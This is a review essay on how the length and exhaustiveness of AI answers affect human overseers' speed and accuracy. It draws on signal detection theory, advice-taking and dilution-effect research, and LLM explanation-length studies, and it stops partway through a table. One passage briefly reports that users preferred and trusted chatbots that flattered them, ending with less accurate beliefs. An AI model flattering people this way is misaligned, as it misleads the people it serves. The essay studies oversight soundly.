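# Exhaustive AI answers and the speed and accuracy of human overseers

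## What does it mean for an AI answer to help an overseer?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Makers of AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, also rely on it by having their products stop and ask the user to approve certain actions. In each case, someone with limited time reads what an AI has produced and decides what to do. An overseer here is any person who must accept, reject, correct or act on an AI system's answers or actions.

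Much of what overseers read is exhaustive output, which includes everything that might be relevant (caveats, alternatives, reasoning, logs), whether or not the decision needs it. The claim examined here is that exhaustive output makes overseers slower and less accurate, even though they can skip parts of it and even when they rate it as more helpful. Testing this claim requires careful definitions of "helpful" and "accurate".

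### Supervising an AI and acting on its advice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where an AI system does a job with or without a human user, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that job and intervene. Its example is an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The emergency clinician who reads a flag and decides on treatment is acting on the AI's advice, while the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is supervising. One person can hold both roles, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong flag and reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain the tool.

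Users of AI agents normally hold both roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user pursues their own goal while also approving the agent's steps and judging whether they are safe, and that the agent generates material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. The distinction still matters because a supervisor has to judge whether the output is right, while someone acting on advice has to decide what to do now and can sometimes decide well from an output that is partly wrong.

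Time is short in both roles. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

People call an AI answer helpful when they rate it highly, when it is complete, or when it improves the decision they make next. An answer can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Only the third concerns what the overseer does, because a rating records how the reader felt about the answer, and completeness can be scored from the text alone with a checklist.

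For oversight, an answer helps if it improves outcomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human involvement as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how far it reduces harm. High ratings don't guarantee these benefits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them, and other work in which people gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs less accurate. This evidence concerns agreeable answers, not long ones, so it doesn't establish whether length can also make ratings and benefits diverge.

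### An incident at a website

For example, suppose a company's website starts returning errors. Its servers share one database, which accepts only a fixed number of connections at a time. A recent configuration change made the servers hold more connections than before, so the database has none left and new requests fail. An AI system investigates, finds this cause and reports it to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to handle emergencies.

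Suppose the report comes in one of two versions. The short version gives the finding and the evidence for it in 80 words. The long version gives the same finding in 1,200 words, along with five alternative causes and the reasoning about each. The engineer must decide whether to undo the change or look elsewhere, without knowing that the AI is right. The engineer is therefore both acting on the AI's advice and supervising it.

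The long report is more complete, and the engineer might well rate it higher in a survey the next day, but it could still have led to the wrong action or delayed the right one.

### Decision time and reliance

Decision time runs from when an overseer receives an output to when they commit to an action, including reading and checking. For the engineer, it starts when the report arrives and ends when they undo the change or decide not to. It excludes the time the AI spent investigating.

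Overreliance means following a wrong AI output when one would have done better without it, and underreliance means failing to follow a correct one. Definitions of overreliance differ on whether the AI's advice must have changed the person's decision for the worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again, and only a switch from a right decision to a wrong one counts. This stricter definition is closer to the question here, since an engineer who would have blamed the wrong component anyway is no worse off for agreeing with a mistaken AI.

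Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is something people do, not a feeling or an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still follow it to save time or effort. Asking overseers how much they trust an AI therefore doesn't reveal how often it misleads them.

An evaluation needs to count both how often overseers reject correct help and how often they accept wrong help, because reducing one error can increase the other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, and the AI led them to abandon a correct answer 1.7% of the time, so underreliance was the more common mistake. When both AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, however, the teams were misled more than 10% of the time.

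Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that illustrates this bias. Eighty students flew simulated flights that required them to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and the other instruments were always right.

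The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls such mistakes omission errors, in which people fail to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students made commission errors by following it 3.92 times on average. The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so blind faith doesn't explain the commission errors.

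The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An aid can be worth having even if it introduces new errors, and any fair test of exhaustive AI answers has to allow for that possibility.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

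### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to reject

If overseers who read longer reports reject more faulty outputs, they may be better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, or they may just be more willing to reject any output. An overseer who rejected everything would catch every fault. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of output apart from the general willingness to reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for studying how people detect AI errors.

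For a reviewer of AI outputs, the "signal" is a fault. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs rejected, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs rejected. A test of the reviewer needs both faulty and sound outputs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a memory test in which someone sees 25 faces they have studied. If they say "yes, I saw that one" to every face, they score 100% whether their memory is perfect or they have none at all.

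The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some faults look innocent and some sound work looks odd. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between them. Both use the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, as their unit. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

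d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound at all. A c of 0 means no lean either way, a negative c means a readiness to reject, and a positive c means a readiness to accept. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses this.)

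Here are invented results for a reviewer who judges 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs under three conditions.

| Condition | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Correct decisions out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reports | 60 | 11 | 149 | 1.48 | +0.49 |
| Long reports that only raise suspicion | 89 | 40 | 149 | 1.48 | −0.49 |
| Long reports that really inform | 89 | 11 | 178 | 2.45 | 0.00 |

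With short reports, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.11) is −1.23, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.23 = 1.48. With long reports that only raise suspicion, the reviewer catches 89 faults instead of 60 but also rejects 29 more pieces of sound work. The total number of correct decisions and d′ both stay the same, because the reviewer rejects more work without getting better at telling sound work from faulty work. A researcher who counted only caught faults would wrongly conclude that these reports had helped. When the long reports do inform the reviewer, the same 89 catches come with no extra false alarms, and d′ rises.

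Half of the outputs in the table are faulty, which is rare in practice. If the base rate (the share of reviewed items that are faulty or dangerous) is 10%, then 1,000 outputs contain 100 faults. With short reports, the reviewer catches 60 faults and rejects 99 sound outputs. The suspicious reviewer catches 89 faults and rejects 360 sound ones. Catching those 29 extra faults is worth the 261 extra false alarms only if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm, as it does in some jobs. A readiness to reject is therefore not a defect in itself, and the right criterion depends on the stakes and the base rate.

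*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats overreliance as a threshold for accepting AI outputs that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. The threshold is only part of the problem, because a reviewer who is poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones will follow wrong outputs wherever it is set.

A change in sensitivity calls for a different remedy than a change in criterion. Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the cause is usually a change in criterion, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

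*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the suspicious pattern, but in AI reviewers rather than people. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied the trace (the account of the steps and checks behind the recommendation) and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. Without those names, adding a detailed trace raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70. Sensitivity stayed roughly level (2.42 and 2.66), while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59.

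The models caught nearly every error even without a trace, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, so there were almost no more errors for them to catch by being more suspicious. Hit rates that close to 100% also make d′ imprecise. The shift occurred mainly in three of the five models and was very small in the other two. Length alone doesn't explain it, since the longest trace led to no more false alarms than the next longest.

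In people, too, the form of AI help can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 participants whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. A lower criterion (c) meant accepting a theme on weaker evidence. Compared with no help, an AI recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with explanations and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the differences in criterion or decision time. Participants who got only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, but they kept roughly the same criterion as people working unaided.

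### How extra output could do harm, and what would show that it doesn't

Extra output could harm an overseer's decisions in three ways. First, it would lengthen decision time, because the engineer with 1,200 words has more to read and check while the website stays down. This delay can be estimated with simple arithmetic. Second, it would lower sensitivity if the engineer misses the sentence about the configuration change because it sits among five other causes. Third, it would increase overreliance if a wrong diagnosis looks sounder with a page of fluent reasoning behind it than it does alone.

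The routes can also affect one another. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a task demands more processing than people have time or capacity for, they may rely on the AI's output without verifying it. In that case, overseers spend less time on a long report than its length implies, but they rely on it too much.

There is also a good argument for exhaustive answers. According to Gaube and colleagues, good monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. An exhaustive answer makes more information available, while a short report can leave out what the overseer needs. Suppose the AI had been wrong, and the true cause was one of the five alternatives. The engineer with the 80-word report would undo a harmless change and wait for a recovery that doesn't come, whereas the engineer with the 1,200-word report might notice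 the mistake, which would be worth a few minutes of reading. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that traces may help when errors are subtle or the evidence is incomplete, which their experiment did not test.

The thesis fails wherever more detail improves decisions enough to justify the added decision time. The evidence for this would be a large enough increase in d′, or decrease in wrong actions, when overseers receive the fuller output. Higher ratings would not show it, and neither would a rise in caught faults with a matching rise in false alarms. How large the improvement must be depends on the work. A reviewer with a week to audit a system can spend an extra hour reading, but an engineer with a website down usually can't.

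## Do people decide better with more advice and more information?

The engineer in the website example receives both advice (undo the change) and information (the evidence and the other possible causes). Psychologists studied how people use each long before AI assistants existed. Their experiments show that advice usually improves decisions. Longer advice and extra facts often leave accuracy unchanged, though people feel better helped or more confident. The evidence that extra material makes decisions worse is weaker, and one of the best-known effects of this kind did not appear in a large replication.

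### How far people move towards advice

Most research on advice uses the judge-adviser experiment, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. It has four steps:

1. The judge estimates a number, such as the calories in an orange.
2. The judge sees an adviser's estimate.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may or may not differ from the first.
4. The researcher compares the estimates with each other and with the truth, and sometimes pays the judge for accuracy.

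Weight of advice measures how far the judge moved, as a fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first estimates 100 calories, the adviser says 60, and the judge settles on 90. The weight of advice is (90 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 0.25. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who averages the two estimates scores 0.5.

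If a judge and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the judge does best by averaging their two estimates. Most judges stay much closer to their own estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, and it was already a standard finding when Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the field in *Advice taking and decision-making*.

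People give more weight to advice from a better adviser. Yaniv and Kleinberger gave some participants in a general-knowledge task a poor adviser and others a good one. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that the average weight of advice was 0.26 for the poor adviser and 0.52 for the good one, and that 0.26 is close to the result of a typical study. In experiments like this, participants learn how good an adviser is by seeing the right answer after each question. An overseer who rarely finds out whether the AI was right lacks this feedback.

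People who discount advice can still get most of its benefit. If judge and adviser each have a typical error of 10 calories, splitting the difference reduces it to 7.1, and giving the advice a weight of only 0.26 reduces it to 7.8. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports a similar pattern in actual decisions. Advice almost always improved on people's first attempts, and in most conditions their final decisions were better than the adviser's, though not as good as an ideal combination of their own judgment and the advice.

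People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, an explanation Yaniv et al. (2012) discuss. If that is right, people should discount an AI's advice less when it lays out its reasons, which is good when the advice is right and bad when it is wrong. Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, doubts that discounting is simply a mistake. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but outside it, being too trusting can be very harmful.

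These experiments suggest that people who have already formed an opinion underrely on advice by default. They are little help in judging the effect of the length of advice, because the adviser usually gives a single number. Bonaccio and Dalal pointed out that advice can also include a recommendation for or against an option, or guidance on how to decide. A 1,200-word incident report may contain all of these.

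### More advisers and longer advice

Yaniv and colleagues report that judges give roughly the same total weight to other people's opinions whether there are two, four or eight of them. Judges therefore miss most of the accuracy that extra opinions could add. In the calorie example, if a judge gives the advisers' average a total weight of 0.26, going from one adviser to eight reduces the typical error only from 7.8 to 7.5 calories. Averaging all nine estimates would reduce it to 3.3.

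This calculation assumes that the advisers make independent errors. Several opinions from one AI system don't meet that assumption, since one misreading of the logs could affect all of them. It may therefore be reasonable to give them little more weight than a single opinion.

Levari, Gilbert and Wilson studied longer advice in "Tips from the top" (2022), which the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes in detail. They used Word Scramble, a game where players make as many words as they can from a board of letters in 60 seconds. When asked whose advice they would want, the more than 1,100 participants in the first study strongly preferred the best players.

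The researchers then tested whether that preference was justified. They had 100 people play six rounds, write advice for future players and rate its quality. The best players thought they had given the best advice. Another 2,085 people played six rounds. After the first round, some read the advice of one randomly chosen adviser, while the rest received none.

Players who received advice did better afterwards, but advice from the best players helped no more, on average, than advice from anyone else. An experiment with darts had a similar result. Recipients still thought the top performers' advice had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about who had written it.

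To find out why, the team had two research assistants, who did not know the hypotheses, score the advice on seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful the advice seemed and how much people thought they had improved, but it did not correlate with how well the advice worked.

This is direct evidence that more advice can raise ratings without improving results, which the research on flattering chatbots could not establish. If people who rate AI answers make the same mistake, training on their ratings will favour longer answers.

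However, the researchers did not randomly assign people shorter or longer versions of the same advice, so something else about the longer advice could have made it appealing. The extra suggestions also did not make players worse. Levari and colleagues suspect that people received more suggestions than they could use, and the magazine The Psychologist points out that longer advice might have helped if people had had more time to absorb it.

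### More information and more confidence

Other researchers gave people more facts instead of more advice. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes one of the oldest of these experiments, which Oskamp published in 1965. Thirty-two psychologists read a case file about a relatively normal person in four parts, each covering a period of that person's life. After each part they took the same kind of test, 25 questions with known answers about the person's personality. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy hardly improved.

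*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) presented a similar result for horse racing. Eight expert handicappers, who predict races from horses' records, looked at a list of 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the five variables they would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 past races, using real data with the horses' identities removed. They judged every race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 variables.

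On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. As they received more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Collins, in *Additional information*, reports that accuracy was 17% with both a smaller set of variables and all 40, while confidence rose from 24% to over 30%.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time to test their consistency. An extract from the talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), a blog post, reports that they changed their rankings considerably, and more so when they had more information. This inconsistency is a problem in itself for oversight, since a reviewer could accept a long report one day and reject it another.

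Both experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. There were only eight handicappers, and three got worse while two got better, which is about what chance would produce if information made no difference. The handicappers also saw their preferred variables first, so the variables added later were ones they considered less useful. Participants in both experiments always went from less information to more, so some of their added confidence may have come from judging the same horses or the same patient repeatedly.

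Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, avoided that last problem by comparing separate groups. All participants predicted professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans less accurate but more confident, and they believed that the names improved their predictions. Participants who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they preferred to bet on familiar teams against the odds. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money and still believed that the names had helped.

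This is the best evidence here that true and apparently useful information can harm a decision. The harm came from what the names brought to mind. An engineer who dealt with a memorable network failure last month could react similarly to a passing mention of the network in a long report. But the result doesn't show that every added fact does harm, because a list of causes that brings nothing particular to mind might do none.

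Confidence can increase more than accuracy even when both improve. In three studies, including one in which college football experts predicted games, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found that additional information raised confidence more than accuracy. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* suggests that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use the information they receive.

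People also misjudge how much information they use. The Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which stock analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each variable. A statistical model built from their predictions described their decisions better than their own explanations did. In such studies, experts typically believe they weigh many factors when their judgments depend mainly on a few. One suggested reason is that people remember having considered each factor at some point, and don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) found the same tendency. So if an overseer reports having used every part of an AI's answer, that is poor evidence that the decision needed every part.

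### The dilution effect

Irrelevant facts could also harm a decision by weakening the effect of relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described this dilution effect in 1981. When useful information came with irrelevant details, their participants made less extreme predictions about how people would behave.

A calculation shows why this is an error. Suppose the engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the configuration change caused the outage. The report then gives a strong sign that it did, such as a count of database connections stuck at the maximum. If this sign is nine times as likely when the change is the cause as when it isn't, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

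Further evidence should multiply these odds. An irrelevant fact is equally likely either way, so it multiplies them by 1 and changes nothing. A weak sign that is 1.5 times as likely when the change is to blame raises them to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. Someone who instead averages the probabilities that each piece of evidence would support alone arrives at different answers:

| Evidence in the report | Correct probability | Probability from averaging |
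|---|---|---|
| Strong sign only | 90% | 90% |
| Strong sign and an irrelevant fact | 90% | 70% |
| Strong sign and a weak sign for the same cause | 93% | 75% |

The last row matters most for AI reports, because even a true, relevant and supporting detail can lower someone's belief in the right answer. An engineer who reasons this way might hesitate to act on a correct diagnosis because the AI gave two reasons for it instead of one. But dilution could help if the AI's diagnosis were wrong and its strongest evidence misleading.

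Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) tested the dilution effect in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. They registered their plan in advance and had 796 participants predict students' grade averages. Some participants saw only information that pointed to high or low grades. Others also saw irrelevant details, such as that a student described himself as cheerful. The researchers found no dilution, even though earlier work had reported it for the same kind of prediction.

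The version with weak but relevant evidence has better support. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments on how people judge a drug's side effects, with 3,059 participants in the United States. When an advert listed minor side effects such as dry mouth alongside severe ones such as stroke, people judged the side effects less severe overall than when it listed only the severe ones. More side effects cannot make a drug safer, so this is a clear error.

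The error was also easy to prevent. Scientific American's *How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks* describes an additional study in which the researchers printed the major side effects in bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Participants then judged the drug about as severely as people who had seen only the major side effects. The list was just as long, so the error came from presenting every side effect as equally important, not from the length alone.

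Researchers disagree about why dilution occurs, and the cause affects whether we should expect it with AI. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, based on an experiment with product descriptions, attributes it partly to the rules of everyday conversation. People normally mention things for a reason, so listeners assume that what they hear is relevant. That assumption is sensible with a colleague who has chosen what to mention, but it fails with an AI system that includes everything possibly relevant. An overseer who knows this might learn to drop the assumption.

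Peters and Rothbart explain dilution differently in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that irrelevant details change how well a person seems to fit a category. Details that are atypical of the category weaken the prediction, while typical ones can strengthen it. If the same holds for incident reports, irrelevant details that are typical of database failures could make a wrong database diagnosis more convincing. Extra detail would then cause overreliance, the opposite of what simple dilution would do.

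*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the idea that people combine evidence badly. Its participants saw simple visual stimuli and judged how strongly each piece of evidence favoured one answer over another. The paper attributes the dilution effect to what people infer from the evidence they see. *The Moral Dilution Effect* extends the effect to judgements of moral character. After the failed replication, however, we can't assume that every irrelevant sentence in an AI's answer weakens the useful ones.

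### When extra information helps

In theory, free information can never make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse on average. Whatever the information turns out to be, the reasoner can still choose the action they would have chosen without it. In symbols, let U be the value of the outcome, a the action and X the extra information:

E[maxₐ E(U | a, X)] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a)

The left side is the average result of choosing the best action after seeing X, and the right side is the result of choosing the single best action without seeing it. Suppose that undoing a configuration change is the right response in 70 of 100 similar outages. A short report that recommends it every time is right 70 times. If an extra log entry reveals the true cause in 20 of the other 30 cases, an engineer who uses it well is right 90 times. If the entry is uninformative, the engineer can ignore it and still be right 70 times.

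Any harm must therefore come from the reader's limitations or from the time it takes to read. The basketball fans, for example, could have ignored the team names but didn't. An overseer also has to read at least some of a paragraph to know it is safe to ignore, which makes the decision slower even if it stays the same. The harm should depend on the reader and the task, and a reader who filters well may benefit from material that would mislead someone else. Collins notes that people have some ability to filter, since they can partly tell valid information from invalid.

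Studies outside the laboratory are also more encouraging. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) followed thousands of forecasters through a three-year tournament on geopolitical events. As information came in, the forecasters became more accurate, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. They were slightly overconfident, and training reduced this. Unlike the participants in Slovic's experiment, they often received news that changed the likely outcome, and they had time to take it in.

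Clinicians' confidence also gives some indication of their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies and found a correlation of 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. That is a stronger relationship than Oskamp's experiment would suggest, but still far too weak to treat a confident reviewer as a correct one.

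The Center for the Study of Intelligence argues that more detail on factors an analyst already considers, and facts about factors that hardly matter, barely improve accuracy. They make analysts more confident because a conclusion appears to rest on so much material. Accuracy improves when analysts get a more correct value for a factor that matters, or better understand which factors matter and how they are related.

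Another 50 log lines showing that the database has no free connections would add almost nothing to what the engineer knows. But one sentence correcting a timestamp would overturn the diagnosis if it showed that the errors began before the configuration change.

Completeness matters more in some jobs than in others. The Center gives the example of assessing whether a military division is ready for combat. Analysts broadly agree on what to check and how to interpret it, so accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. An overseer who checks an AI system against a fixed list of requirements is in much the same position, and a missing item could be a serious failure.

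Diagnosis is different because the people doing it must first work out what matters. The Center cites research in which medical students who said they aimed to collect information thoroughly, instead of forming and testing hypotheses, made significantly less accurate diagnoses than average. Weaker students may have preferred to collect more, so the finding doesn't prove that thoroughness caused the errors. But it fits the Center's advice to look for facts that separate one explanation from another. An engineer whose website is down, for example, would ask what would be different if the configuration change were not the cause.

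## Does the length of an AI answer change how well people judge it?

Nobody deliberately varied the length of the Word Scramble advice, but researchers can do this with a language model. They can have it explain the same answer in ten, thirty or a hundred words and show different versions to different people. Results so far suggest that a longer explanation makes people more willing to believe an answer, at least up to 50 or 100 words. It is much less clear whether length also changes people's ability to catch a wrong answer.

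### Confidence grows with length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge answers from three language models, all long out of date. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as physics and history. GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

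The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might write next, so researchers can compare the probabilities it assigned to option C and option A. Participants did not see these probabilities and had to judge from the text alone.

People's estimates of whether an answer was right were worse than the model's own confidence in two ways. The first is what the paper calls the calibration gap. When a well-calibrated judge rates answers as 80% likely to be right, 80% of them are right. People's estimates were much further from this ideal than the models' were. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the AI's accuracy.

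The other is the discrimination gap, which concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. If confidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), which gives a d′ of about 1 for the models and a little over 0.3 for the people.

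A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the model's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The researchers also varied whether the model sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations of length and certainty, so differences between questions can't explain the results.

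People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still with a long explanation. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations (equivalent to a d′ of 0.14) and 0.57 for statements of certainty without reasons (a d′ of 0.25), and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. Longer text therefore acted like a change of criterion, making people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

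These scores are even lower than in the first experiment, probably because the model's stated certainty was unrelated to its real confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the two matched, both gaps narrowed. A few words that accurately conveyed the model's confidence therefore helped, while extra reasoning had not. Even then, participants' own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's.

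That lack of knowledge limits what we can conclude from the experiment about expert overseers. Participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another they were right only 33% of the time. A longer explanation of the physics does little to help someone who can't follow it, but an engineer might find the flaw in it. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not detectably better at judging the AI, though self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise.

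The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment didn't completely isolate length. Steyvers and colleagues cite research on peer review that did, in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

Experiments comparing some explanation with none show mixed effects on confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations appeared, with no gain in accuracy over the AI's prediction alone. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations changed neither confidence nor the number of suggestions people accepted.

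### Catching errors in short, medium and long answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested error-catching more directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They showed 15 GPT-5 outputs to each of 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics. The questions came from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which asks, for example, whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each output gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the output was correct. Eight outputs were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact.

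The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words. After collecting them, the researchers sorted them by length into short, medium and long thirds. The percentages below are their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. I calculated d′ and c from those estimates.

| Length of output | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) | −0.12 | +0.63 |
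| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 0.99 | +0.39 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.32 | +0.66 |

The false-alarm rate used to calculate these d′ values is 100% minus the share of right outputs that participants accepted. For short outputs, d′ is about zero, which means participants couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The experiment is too small to support the natural explanation for these numbers, which is that a short answer gives the reader too little to check and a long one makes the contradiction harder to find. Carrying the intervals through the formula gives rough ranges for d′ of −0.8 to 0.5 for short outputs, 0.4 to 1.5 for medium and −0.5 to 1.1 for long. The advantage of medium over long outputs could easily be chance.

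A worse problem is that the short, medium and long outputs answered different questions. Only seven outputs were wrong, an average of just over two per length, so one unusually obvious error could have produced the whole medium-length advantage. The researchers adjusted for how difficult each question was, but no adjustment can do much with so few questions. They also didn't record reading time, so nobody knows whether participants read the long outputs to the end.

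The errors were also unusual in that the reasoning was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so a careful reader could catch every one by comparing the last line with the lines above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". An AI that has misdiagnosed an outage would usually give reasons that lead to the misdiagnosis, so the engineer would have no such mismatch to notice.

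Participants leaned strongly towards accepting the AI's outputs. The criterion c is positive at every length, and they accepted about 70% or more of both the short and the long wrong outputs. Their accuracy depended more on whether the AI was right than on how much it wrote.

### When the overseer knows something the AI doesn't

Overseers often have information that an AI lacks. An engineer might remember that a colleague was moving the database that morning, which isn't in any log. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect what they know.

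Their 752 participants played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw each candidate's scores for education and experience. The next 20 rounds added a score for personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers didn't give this third score to the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told participants so. In every round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

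One group saw a "thinking" message and then only the recommendation. A second group also saw one argument for it, and a third saw three. In the paper's example, the text with one argument has about 60 words and the text with three has about 180.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without the extra score | Agreement with the AI, with the extra score | Accuracy gained from the extra score |
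|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
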